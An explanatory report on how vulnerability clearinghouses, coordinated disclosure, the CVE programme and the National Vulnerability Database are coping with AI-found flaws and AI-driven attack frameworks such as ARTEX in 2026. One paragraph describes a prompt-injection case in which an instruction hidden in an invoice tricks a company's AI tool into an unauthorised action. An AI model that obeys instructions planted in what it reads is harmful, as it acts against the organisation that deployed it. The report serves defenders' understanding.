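# Government vulnerability clearinghouses and classified threat sharing against AI-enabled cyberattacks

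## Software flaws, threat information and what AI has changed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should not allow. To help defenders, governments run or fund clearinghouses, which collect reports of flaws from many sources, check and merge them, and pass them to the people who must act. Governments also share threat information with companies and other governments, telling them what they know about attackers, including some things intelligence agencies learned in secret. Both arrangements are much older than today's AI models. In 2026 those models became good enough at finding and exploiting flaws to strain both, and the United States opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI.

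### The life of a flaw

In an invented example, a small company sells a program that 10,000 clinics use to receive documents from patients over the web. The program saves each uploaded file under whatever name the patient typed, without checking it. Someone who types a folder path into the name can therefore put a file anywhere on the clinic's server, including the folder from which the server runs programs. The missing check is the vulnerability. It does no harm on its own and could remain in the program for ten years.

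To do harm, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a method that takes advantage of the vulnerability. Here it might be a short script that uploads a small program into the wrong folder and runs it, giving the attacker control of the server and access to the patient records. This exploit would be easy to write. Others take weeks, because modern systems have defences that an attacker must get past even after learning where the flaw is.

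Suppose a security researcher notices the missing check before any criminal does. She writes a harmless exploit to prove the flaw is real and reports it privately to the company. Until the company issues a fix, the flaw is a zero-day, and the clinics have nothing to install. The fix, or patch, is a changed piece of code. Writing it might take a day, and testing that it breaks nothing for 10,000 clinics might take a month. The company then releases the patch and publishes a notice.

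Releasing a patch raises the danger for clinics that do not install it at once, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and work back to the flaw. If 6,000 of 10,000 clinics install the patch in the first week, an attacker with an exploit on day eight still has 4,000 targets. Some of those clinics rely on a contractor who visits once a month. Others do not know they run the program, because it came inside a larger records system they bought from another company.

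Many commercial products contain Log4j, a free logging component, often without any record of it. After hackers attacked Log4j in 2021, CISA (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected products, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

### Facts about flaws and facts about attackers

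"The program does not check file names" describes a flaw. At first only the company can fix it, but once a patch exists, every clinic has to install it. "A group working from these servers is breaking into clinics to steal billing records" describes who is attacking, how, and whom. This information is useful even to a clinic that has no patch to install, since staff can look for those servers in their logs.

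The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published an example of facts about attackers on 5 December 2026, in a notice titled *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The notice lists network addresses from which attacks had come and describes typical behaviour, such as creating several accounts within seconds. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) put the number of addresses at 102. Each is a threat indicator, a piece of information that helps to recognise an attack. Indicators go out of date, and the FBI told readers to vet the addresses before blocking them, because cloud companies reassign addresses and one that belonged to an attacker in October may belong to a harmless business by December.

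Governments often classify what they know about attackers to protect how they learned it. If an agency has tapped a hacking group's server, a warning that names the group's next target also reveals that someone is listening. The group then moves to another server and the agency loses its access. Leaving out the method doesn't help much, since the detail alone may point to its only possible source. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defence, stated in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that its assessments combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Somebody has to separate the secret material from the public material before a water company can read such an assessment.

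Information about software flaws is usually not classified. The person who found the flaw is often a private researcher, the person who must fix it may be an unpaid volunteer, and neither has a security clearance. The patch will reveal the flaw anyway. The finder and the software's maker therefore keep the details private for some weeks by mutual agreement, not because of state secrecy. The one large exception is a flaw that an intelligence agency finds and would like to use. A report that attackers are already exploiting a flaw is both flaw information and threat information, and it may be the most useful fact for a clinic deciding what to patch tonight.

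Five US bodies come up often in this work. CISA is the civilian agency that helps federal departments, states and operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and also protects the government's most sensitive systems, so it has an interest both in fixing flaws and in using them. The Treasury deals with the security of banks and payment systems. It became the lead department for the new clearinghouse in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The National Cyber Director is the White House official who coordinates cyber policy across departments. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University coordinates the private reporting and repair of flaws with government money, though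 it is not a government agency.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale, saying it was too good at hacking. It instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme started with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

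Anthropic reported that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company defines a zero-day as a flaw unknown to the software's developers, which is slightly different from a flaw without a fix. Its announcement gave three examples. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, which a wide range of software uses to process video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

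All three had patches by then. For many of the rest, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that conceals the details now but will let the company prove later that it had them in April. That is responsible, but it meant outsiders could not verify much of the headline number.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by an independent research group, examined how large an advance Mythos Preview was in building exploits and in finding flaws, and reached a clear answer only for building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill, most of them tests of exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's rival model GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Britain's AI Security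 Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also ran Mythos Preview through simulated attacks on whole networks. The model completed one of these, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it before. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found that serious ones ran 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The new model may not explain all of this increase. Project Glasswing also brought a great deal of money, and Epoch AI could not rule out that older models would have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of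 the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for moving data over the internet, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with other AI scanners.

Epoch AI thought the practical gain in finding flaws was mostly fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws are serious. That matters because checking reports takes a lot of skilled time, and a working exploit shows that a flaw is real. The cause of the spike hardly matters to the people who must write patches. If spending caused most of the spike, reports will keep coming wherever people pay for AI scanning, whoever has access to the best model.

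That access has since widened. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Claude Mythos 5 in June, and since 6 October qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to its most capable models. More vulnerabilities are also being fixed. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Martin also reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

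### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers had also started to use AI. Starks (2026) reported in *AI-fueled attacks pose 'active threat' to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* that US agencies had warned in August that hackers were aiming AI-generated scripts at Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment in places such as waterworks. By the end of the year, the agencies' main worry was a class of software they call agentic offensive frameworks. Such a framework connects a language model to hacking tools and lets the model work through an attack by itself, scanning a target, trying something, reading the error message and changing its next attempt.

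The best-known framework is ARTEX, which began in July as a free tool for testing one's own defences. Criminals were using it by August. GitHub, which hosted the code, took it down on 8 October, but copies were already circulating. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) included a count of ARTEX control panels visible on the open internet between June and late November. The news site ThreatRoundup (2026) summarised the count as 8,427 panels, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count shows how far the tool has spread but is not a reliable measure of how many attacks took place.

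Three government warnings followed within two weeks:

- On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, recounted. It put this down to the frameworks in combination with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.
- On 1 December, in CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the agency confirmed that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, at state and local governments and at infrastructure operators.
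- On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, government and law enforcement among them. For ARTEX alone it listed ten sectors under attack since August, from finance and energy to healthcare and law, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, noted.

The FBI and CISA write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because, as Skinner explained, an executive order requires it. The term therefore doesn't indicate how capable the attacking software is.

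None of the three agencies has published a count of attacks. The FBI named no victims, and a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig's (2026) report on the bulletin, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. The agencies are in a good position to know, and "a marked rise" may well be right, but nobody outside them can tell whether it means a doubling or a tenfold increase.

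The agencies are much more definite that the attacks are hardly new. According to CISA, the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that later ones may be built for stealth. People still choose the targets and supervise the runs. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection between two programs could once go unnoticed for years, but a framework may now find it in minutes.

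The NCSC was less reassuring in December, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), most likely because it was assessing something different. In November it was describing attacks that had already happened, many of them run on cheap models, and in December it was describing the progress of the most advanced models.

Public evidence up to the end of 2026 shows little overlap between the surge in flaws found by AI and the surge in attacks run by AI. Attackers were mostly getting in through old flaws, stolen passwords and careless settings, while the newly found flaws went to the people who write patches. Handling new zero-days faster would therefore have stopped few of the autumn attacks. The concern is that this will change, because every patch for an AI-found flaw helps attackers locate the flaw, and they now have tools that can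 try it on thousands of unpatched systems with little effort.

Flaws in AI systems themselves also come under AI and cybersecurity, but they are a large subject of their own, separate from both surges. In an example from the FBI's December notice, a company sets up an AI tool to read incoming invoices, and an attacker hides an instruction in the text of one, which tricks the tool into an action nobody authorised. The weakness is in how the tool treats what it reads. The OpenBSD flaw, by contrast, was an ordinary mistake in ordinary code that an AI model found, and an ARTEX intrusion is an ordinary break-in that uses an AI model for the legwork. Clearinghouses and threat sharing were developed to deal with ordinary software and the people who attack it, and that is where AI-found flaws and AI-run attacks are now arriving in bulk.

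## How a reported flaw gets from its finder to a fix

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it once it is fixed or an agreed date has passed. The practice depends mostly on custom. A researcher who finds a flaw could instead post it online the same day, sell it to a broker or tell nobody, so the custom will last only as long as finders believe that private reports lead to fixes.

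### From the first email to the public notice

The researcher who found the flaw in the clinics' upload program first has to find out whom to tell. Large software makers publish an address for security reports, but a company of twelve people may have only a sales inbox. Her report names the version she tested, lists the steps that trigger the flaw and includes her harmless exploit. Once the company acknowledges the report, she knows that a person has it, and both sides have a date to count from, although the company hasn't yet agreed that the flaw is real.

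An engineer at the company then tries to reproduce the flaw by installing the same version and following the finder's steps. Sometimes the flaw doesn't appear because the finder used an unusual setting or an old release, and the engineer has to ask her questions. If the file lands in the wrong folder, the engineer checks which other versions behave the same way and gives that list, with the confirmed steps, to whoever is responsible for the faulty code.

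Someone outside the company may maintain the flawed code. Suppose the company copied its upload function from a free library that 200 other products also use. Patching only the clinic program would reveal the flaw while those products were still open to attack. The company therefore has to pass the report to the library's maintainers, who may be two volunteers, and wait for them to fix it.

Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to an embargo, a fixed period of secrecy. The developers write the fix and often send the researcher a test version so she can try to bypass it. Someone reserves a CVE identifier, a number in the worldwide Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, so all later notices identify the flaw by the same number. On the agreed day, the company releases the patch and its notice, the CVE record becomes public, and the researcher publishes her own account.

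CISA runs a similar process for flaws that people report to it. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* lists five steps: collection, analysis, mitigation coordination, application of mitigation and disclosure. In the fourth step, which has no counterpart in the clinic example, CISA works with the maker where necessary to give users time to obtain, test and install a fix before the public hears of the flaw. That could work for an industrial controller with forty customers, since the maker can telephone them all, but it is hard to imagine for a web browser.

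Two international standards apply to the maker's side of this work. ISO/IEC 29147, on disclosure, covers how a company receives and acknowledges outsiders' reports and what it publishes at the end. ISO/IEC 30111, on handling, covers the internal work in between, when engineers confirm the flaw, decide how urgent it is, and build and test the fix. A company could follow either standard and neglect the other, for example by answering every report but assigning no one to write patches. Neither standard sets a deadline for the patch.

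### When one flaw has many owners

Most reports involve one finder and one maker, who can handle the process themselves. A coordinator such as CERT/CC becomes useful when the maker doesn't answer, when the two sides disagree about the flaw or the publication date, or when the finder wants to stay anonymous. When one flaw affects dozens of makers, a coordinator is almost indispensable, because a lone researcher has no list of whom to call and no authority to hold competing companies to a common publication date.

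In mid-July 2017, the Belgian researcher Mathy Vanhoef wrote to several makers about KRACK, a flaw affecting Wi-Fi security. He realised from their replies that the fault lay in the standard that protects Wi-Fi networks, and so in practically every Wi-Fi device. CERT/CC sent a broad notification on 28 August, and the flaw was made public on 16 October. The OpenBSD project, which had heard of the flaw in July, did not want to hold back a finished fix and released it early, at the end of August, with Vanhoef's consent. Vanhoef later called that consent a mistake, because others could have rediscovered the flaw by reading the patch, and said that OpenBSD would in future hear about flaws nearer the end of an embargo.

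At that time CERT/CC worked largely by encrypted email, with a coordinator in the middle relaying questions from one maker to the next. In 2020 it opened VINCE, a web platform on which finders, makers and coordinators handle a report together. A case with many makers runs roughly as follows:

1. The finder fills in a form describing the flaw, the products she believes contain it and any contact she has had with their makers. She also chooses whether CERT/CC may pass on her name.
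2. A coordinator decides whether the case needs CERT/CC at all. If it does, the coordinator opens it and invites the makers, who can all read the report and join one shared discussion.
3. Each maker checks its own products and marks itself affected, not affected or unknown. It can add a statement for customers.
4. The coordinator reserves CVE numbers if no maker has done so, drafts a public note and lets the participants correct it.
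5. On the agreed date CERT/CC publishes the note with every maker's status, including those that never replied.

The published list of statuses puts some pressure on makers, since customers can see which ones did not respond. But every maker that joins the case brings in more people who could leak the flaw, and the slowest maker tends to push back the date for the rest.

CISA sponsored VINCE and used it for its own cases until September 2026, when it moved to a platform called VINCE-NT ("New Technology"). *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reported that CISA now hosts and manages the system itself, whereas Carnegie Mellon hosted the original. Makers and researchers must send new reports for CISA to VINCE-NT, while inactive cases stay on VINCE, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*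 (Poireault, 2026). CISA says its platform will offer easier forms, partly automated advisories, better sorting of urgent reports and stronger support for cases with many parties. Automating the advisories makes sense because it takes clerical work away from coordinators whose time is scarce.

### Why 45 days, and why 90

A maker has little reason to hurry to fix a privately reported flaw unless the flaw will eventually be made public, so finders and coordinators set deadlines. CERT/CC and CISA both use 45 days, but in different ways. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, allows 90 days.

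| | CERT/CC | CISA | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Initial report | First attempt to contact the maker | Report to the maker |
| Publication | After 45 days, with or without a patch | As early as 45 days, if the maker is unresponsive or won't set a reasonable schedule | After 90 days without a patch, or 30 days after a patch that arrives in time |
| Exceptions | Earlier or later for active attacks, unusually serious threats or flaws in a standard | Similar, with allowance for critical infrastructure and the time customers need | 7 days if attackers already use the flaw; up to 14 extra days if a patch is imminent |

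CERT/CC says its rule balances the public's need to know against makers' need for time to respond. It considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. Project Zero wanted a deadline that most makers could meet and that it could then enforce equally on all of them, including Google. Its extra 30 days after a patch give users time to install the patch before the technical details are published. The two policies differ less in practice than on paper, because CERT/CC's coordinators can move the date if circumstances require it and Project Zero seldom moves its own.

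Publishing an unpatched flaw can help attackers, but Project Zero says it rarely has to do so. By July 2019, makers had fixed about 96% of its reported flaws before the deadline. That is good evidence that deadlines work on companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which have permanent security teams. It is much weaker evidence that they work on two volunteers maintaining a software library, who can't hire anyone to help them meet a deadline.

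Any deadline also carries the risk that someone else will find the flaw before it expires. Katie Noble, an Intel director who sits on the CVE programme's board, said in March 2026 that the average time from identifying a flaw to an active exploit had shrunk from months or years to days or hours, according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026). If two people can use the same AI model to search the same code, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days may protect users less than it used to. However, a shorter deadline would not make a patch easier to write.

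In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing the maker and product affected by each flaw within about a week of reporting it, along with the date the deadline would expire but no technical detail. The change was meant to help companies that build other people's code into their own products. These companies often learn of a fix only when it is public, and their customers stay exposed until the companies add it to their products.

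### Log4Shell

Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 in the logging component Log4j, is the standard example of that delay. Java programs use Log4j to record events. Since 2013, it had also interpreted some of the text it recorded. If that text contained a lookup instruction pointing to an attacker's server, Log4j would fetch code from the server and run it. An attacker only had to type the instruction somewhere a program was likely to log it, such as a login form or a Minecraft chat message.

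On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported the Log4j flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit under which volunteers maintain the software. The volunteers confirmed it and began preparing a fix in their public code repository, where anyone could see the changes. The internet company Cloudflare later found traces of attacks from 1 December. On 9 December somebody posted a working exploit, and Apache released a patched version by the next day. That patch was incomplete, and three more releases followed, the last on 28 December.

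Apache took 16 days from the report to release the first patch and 34 to release the last, well inside CERT/CC's limit. The patch alone did not protect most organisations, because their copy of Log4j had come inside another product, often inside a component of a component. Google researchers examined the main public collection of Java packages and found that in more than 80% of the affected packages, Log4j was more than one level down the chain of dependencies. Each maker in the chain had to wait for the one below it, insert the new version, test its own product and publish its own notice. Then its customers had to install the update. Thousands of companies were working through these later steps of disclosure at the same time, when the exploit was already public.

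CERT/CC and CISA kept public lists of affected products and added to them as makers responded. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts, examined the episode in 2022. One federal department told the board it had spent 33,000 staff hours responding. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

A longer embargo on the Log4j flaw would hardly have helped, because thousands of companies could not have kept it secret and nobody had a list of the companies that needed to know. The slowest steps were finding every product that contained Log4j and getting new versions onto customers' machines. Faster work by the Log4j volunteers would not have shortened either step, and neither would an AI model that finds and patches a flaw in an afternoon.

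### CVE numbers and the National Vulnerability Database

Apache's four December releases addressed four flaws. Each flaw had its own CVE number, so an administrator could work out which ones a given copy still had. Attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint software also involved four CVE numbers. Discussing those attacks in 2025, Chris Butera of CISA said defenders needed an "exact, unique way to identify the specific vulnerability", The Record reported.

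CVE dates from 1999. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, helps run it under a federal contract, and CISA is the sole federal sponsor. More than 530 numbering authorities worldwide assign the numbers, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. Each authority covers its own area, so Microsoft numbers flaws in Microsoft products. The small company in the clinic example probably isn't an authority, and would ask CERT/CC for a number or, failing that, MITRE. The authority reserves a number during the embargo and fills in the public record on the day of publication. Organisations called Roots recruit authorities and oversee the quality of their records, and CISA and MITRE are the top-level Roots.

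A CVE record may contain little more than a short description, the product's name and a link. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, adds to these records in its National Vulnerability Database. According to *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at NIST's parent department, the Department of Commerce, NIST's system copies each new record within about an hour. Contract analysts then "enrich" it with a severity score, the type of programming mistake, further references, and a list of the exact products and versions affected, in a standard format that software can read.

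An organisation with thousands of computers depends heavily on that product statement, because its scanning tool compares the programs it has installed with the list of known flaws. If the record for the clinic program lists only "upload module, older releases", the tool finds no match and nobody at the clinic gets an alert. Analysts write these statements by hand, and a company has to send an email to add a product to NIST's dictionary of names. CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024 but stopped writing product statements that December, partly because they took so long. This left NIST as the only government source of them.

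### Lapsed and nearly lapsed contracts

The database broke down first. In February 2024 NIST's contract for analysts lapsed and enrichment all but stopped. The contractor was ineligible to compete for a contract reserved for small businesses because a larger company had bought it in January 2021. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that NIST managers knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement in place until May 2024. The new team did not finish its training until November. CISA also stopped contributing to the database's budget. It had paid nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half the database's funding.

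NIST announced that it would clear the backlog, then about 13,000 records, by the end of September 2024. That required processing about 6,200 records a month, but the analysts have never processed more than 5,000. By the end of 2025 the backlog exceeded 27,000. The auditors also counted at least 21,000 cases in which NIST and CISA had duplicated each other's enrichment work, sometimes through the same contractor. NIST called the evaluation incomplete but accepted all six recommendations, including one to write the database's first strategic plan.

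The CVE programme came close to a similar failure. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that its federal funding would run out the next day. Within hours, CISA extended the contract for 11 months. An official later said that a broad contracting review had briefly delayed the renewal. The programme never stopped assigning CVE numbers, and MITRE remained the operator. But Noble said that the board, which was supposed to guide the programme, had known nothing of any contract dispute.

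Others concluded that they should not depend on one American contract. Veterans of the programme set up a CVE Foundation to raise money from several kinds of donor, because MITRE may accept only federal funds. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched a vulnerability database the following month, though it had already been planning one and still uses CVE numbers. A more radical project, the Global CVE Allocation System, lets organisations create records independently. If several systems number the same flaw separately, defenders will have to match the lists themselves, which CVE was created to make unnecessary.

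NIST meanwhile stopped trying to enrich every record. In 2025 its analysts completed nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind, partly because AI was adding to the number of reports. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would give priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software the government defines as critical. Other new records still appear in the database, labelled "lowest priority". NIST also moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can email to request enrichment, which NIST will schedule "as resources allow".

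Much of the lost work can be replaced, since nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVE records already supplied their own severity scores and NIST was often repeating their work. The product statements are harder to replace. The clinics' upload program might well fall outside all three priority groups until somebody attacked it, when an automatic alert would come too late for the first victims.

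### Plans to rebuild the public record

In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database, with replies due by 13 October. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the questions included whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough when AI is in wide use. NIST wants vulnerability management to be continuous and automated instead of based on periodic patching. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* reports that the agency has started work on V-etalon, an AI tool to help with enrichment, and on a revision of its product-naming scheme.

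Nick Leiserson, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek answered NIST's questions about the National Vulnerability Database for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, together with the Software Safety Institute. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem, not only the database. The same three had set out a plan for the CVE programme's next 25 years a year earlier, in *CVE at a Crossroads* (2025). They wanted minimum requirements for a usable record and regular measurement of each numbering authority against them, American Banker reported. Lord, who sits on the CVE board, argued that the programme should check quality when an authority issues a record, because it currently accepts free text that breaks defenders' automated tools.

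Stricter entry rules for CVE records seem the right place to start, because a numbering authority that makes the software knows exactly which versions have the flaw, while a NIST analyst has to work this out from public information. Poor records also make more work for the people who use them. Madison Ficorilli of the code-hosting site GitHub said that curating CVE data now takes five to eight times longer than it used to because of poor quality. Stricter rules could discourage small projects from publishing records at all, though, so the programme would have to make complete records easy to write.

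CISA has adopted the same aim, at least in outline. On 23 September it published a plan for a "Quality Era", covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. By then numbering authorities had published over 67,000 records in 2026 (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). In May the auditors had projected that the full-year total would pass 60,000. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, told Starks that nothing in the plan would fix the biggest problem, the large and growing share of new records with no machine-readable software identifier. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck pointed out that the programme could already measure many of the plan's proposed indicators of success but doesn't publish them.

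An amendment to the annual defence bill, reported in June (DiMolfetta, 2026) and later submitted by Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, would write CVE and CISA's role in it into law. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member and former CISA official, reviewed the text for the security company runZero (2026). Money for the programme could remain available until spent, instead of expiring with the fiscal year. A new board of 15 would set policy, with up to seven permanent seats for CISA, NIST and the top-level Roots. CISA's director would appoint the other members and could remove them only for specific causes. CISA and NIST would also have to write a ten-year modernisation plan.

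The present board has 24 seats, including three for liaisons. CISA holds three of the 24 and appoints nobody, but it has plenty of influence because it pays for everything. Beardsley liked the idea of a board with real authority to get the website updated and the data improved, but worried that open US government control might encourage other countries to build their own systems.

CISA welcomed legal recognition but objected to detailed rules. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then its branch chief for vulnerability response and coordination, told the Black Hat conference in August that "when you overdefine how to execute the thing", the law becomes restrictive. She gave the example of a pilot that will let selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find with their own models. She said the programme might need leaders with AI expertise, and that a law prescribing who may sit on the board or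 how new participants join could get in the way. She did not claim that this proposal would block the pilot.

Her objection is somewhat persuasive against a fixed list of board seats, and perhaps more so against a ten-year plan in a field that changed so much between April and December 2026, but it is very weak against the funding provision. Flexibility did not help CVE in April 2025, when the programme's future depended on one contract renewal that its board knew nothing about. Congress could secure the funding and require advance notice of any lapse while leaving board membership to bylaws that the programme can amend.

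So far it has done neither. On 29 June, the House Rules Committee put the amendment on a list for debate, but the next day the House voted down the rule governing that debate, according to runZero. Government Executive later reported that the committee did not select the amendment for floor consideration and that the full House did not vote on it in July. Cerkovnik has since left for another job, which she was expected to start in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). CISA has said it will keep funding CVE.

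## Why AI-found flaws overload the people who fix them

Before AI models could find flaws, a skilled researcher might read code for weeks to produce one good report, and a handful of maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, could usually deal with the reports they received. AI models have made finding flaws much faster, but checking a report and writing a safe patch still take hours or days of an experienced person's time, and the number of such people has hardly grown.

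### What an AI system sends to a maintainer

An AI system looks for flaws much as a human researcher does. It reads the code and picks out a place where something might go wrong, such as an unchecked length. It builds the program and runs it, usually with a tool that halts the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. Then it tries inputs until one makes the program fail. Developers call that input a reproducer. Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its models find on a public dashboard, which lists one in libass, a library that draws subtitles on videos. A malformed subtitle file makes libass read past the end of its memory, so the reproducer would be a subtitle file.

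A typical report contains the reproducer, the flaw's location in the code, an explanation, a severity rating and sometimes a proposed patch. Running the reproducer takes minutes, and software can do it. Google's CodeMender builds exploits and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, to check whether a flaw is exploitable, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*.

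A crash doesn't prove that the mistake is a vulnerability, though. Suppose only the administrator of a clinic's server could trigger the faulty upload from the earlier example. The administrator can already put files anywhere, so the flaw lets nobody do anything new. It is a bug, and the company should probably fix it, but it doesn't need an embargo or a CVE number. To tell the difference, someone has to know how people use the program and who controls its inputs. The same person then has to judge the severity and search for earlier reports of the same mistake, which may describe a different symptom.

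AI models have become very good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In October, Google reported that its Gemini 4 Carbon model, which it offered first to vetted defenders, scored 88.2% on another security test, SEC-bench Pro (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*).

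### The arithmetic of a backlog

Reports arrive at rate *a*, and maintainers can check them at rate *c* and fix confirmed flaws at rate *f*. Suppose a project gets 30 reports a week, of which ten are false, five repeat flaws already reported, and fifteen describe new flaws. The volunteers can check 20 reports and fix six flaws a week. They check reports in the order they arrive, so about half of those 20 need a fix.

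The number of unchecked reports then grows by *a* − *c*, or ten a week. The number of confirmed but unfixed flaws grows by four a week, since the volunteers confirm ten and fix six. After half a year, the project has 260 unchecked reports and 104 confirmed flaws without a patch. A report that arrives then waits 13 weeks before anyone opens it, one day longer than a 90-day disclosure deadline.

The table adds one remedy at a time and follows each week's new reports.

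| | Reports arriving (*a*) | Checking capacity (*c*) | Unchecked pile | New flaws confirmed | Fixing capacity (*f*) | Unfixed pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30 | 20 | grows by 10 | 10 | 6 | grows by 4 |
| Filter out false reports | 20 | 20 | steady | 15 | 6 | grows by 9 |
| Also merge duplicates | 15 | 20 | spare capacity of 5 | 15 | 6 | grows by 9 |
| Also attach a tested fix | 15 | 16 | spare capacity of 1 | 15 | 12 | grows by 3 |
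| Also add one developer | 15 | 16 | spare capacity of 1 | 15 | 16 | shrinks by 1 |

Even a perfect filter makes the unfixed pile grow faster, because the volunteers now confirm fifteen real flaws a week and still fix six. Users are no worse off, since those flaws already existed, but the filter alone doesn't make them safer. Merging duplicates frees some checking time, which the volunteers could spend on old reports. Attached fixes are assumed to double the number of repairs, but reviewing them takes up some checking time. Only the extra developer raises *f* above the number of new flaws. Even then, the pile shrinks by only one flaw a week, so the 104 from the first half-year would take two years to clear.

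If this project had been able to fix 16 flaws a week from the start, the filter would have been enough. Whether checking or fixing is the slower step differs from project to project, so it helps to find out before paying for a remedy.

### What Anthropic's dashboard shows

Anthropic's models produce candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that no one has checked yet. Six outside security firms try to reproduce candidates, judge their severity and write reports for maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

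As of May 2026, maintainers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 flaws Anthropic had reported. Coopersmith (2026) copied these figures to a security mailing list that month in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote both ISO standards on handling vulnerability reports, cited the same figures in July in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, because Anthropic hadn't updated the dashboard. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, gives the number of candidate flaws at that time.

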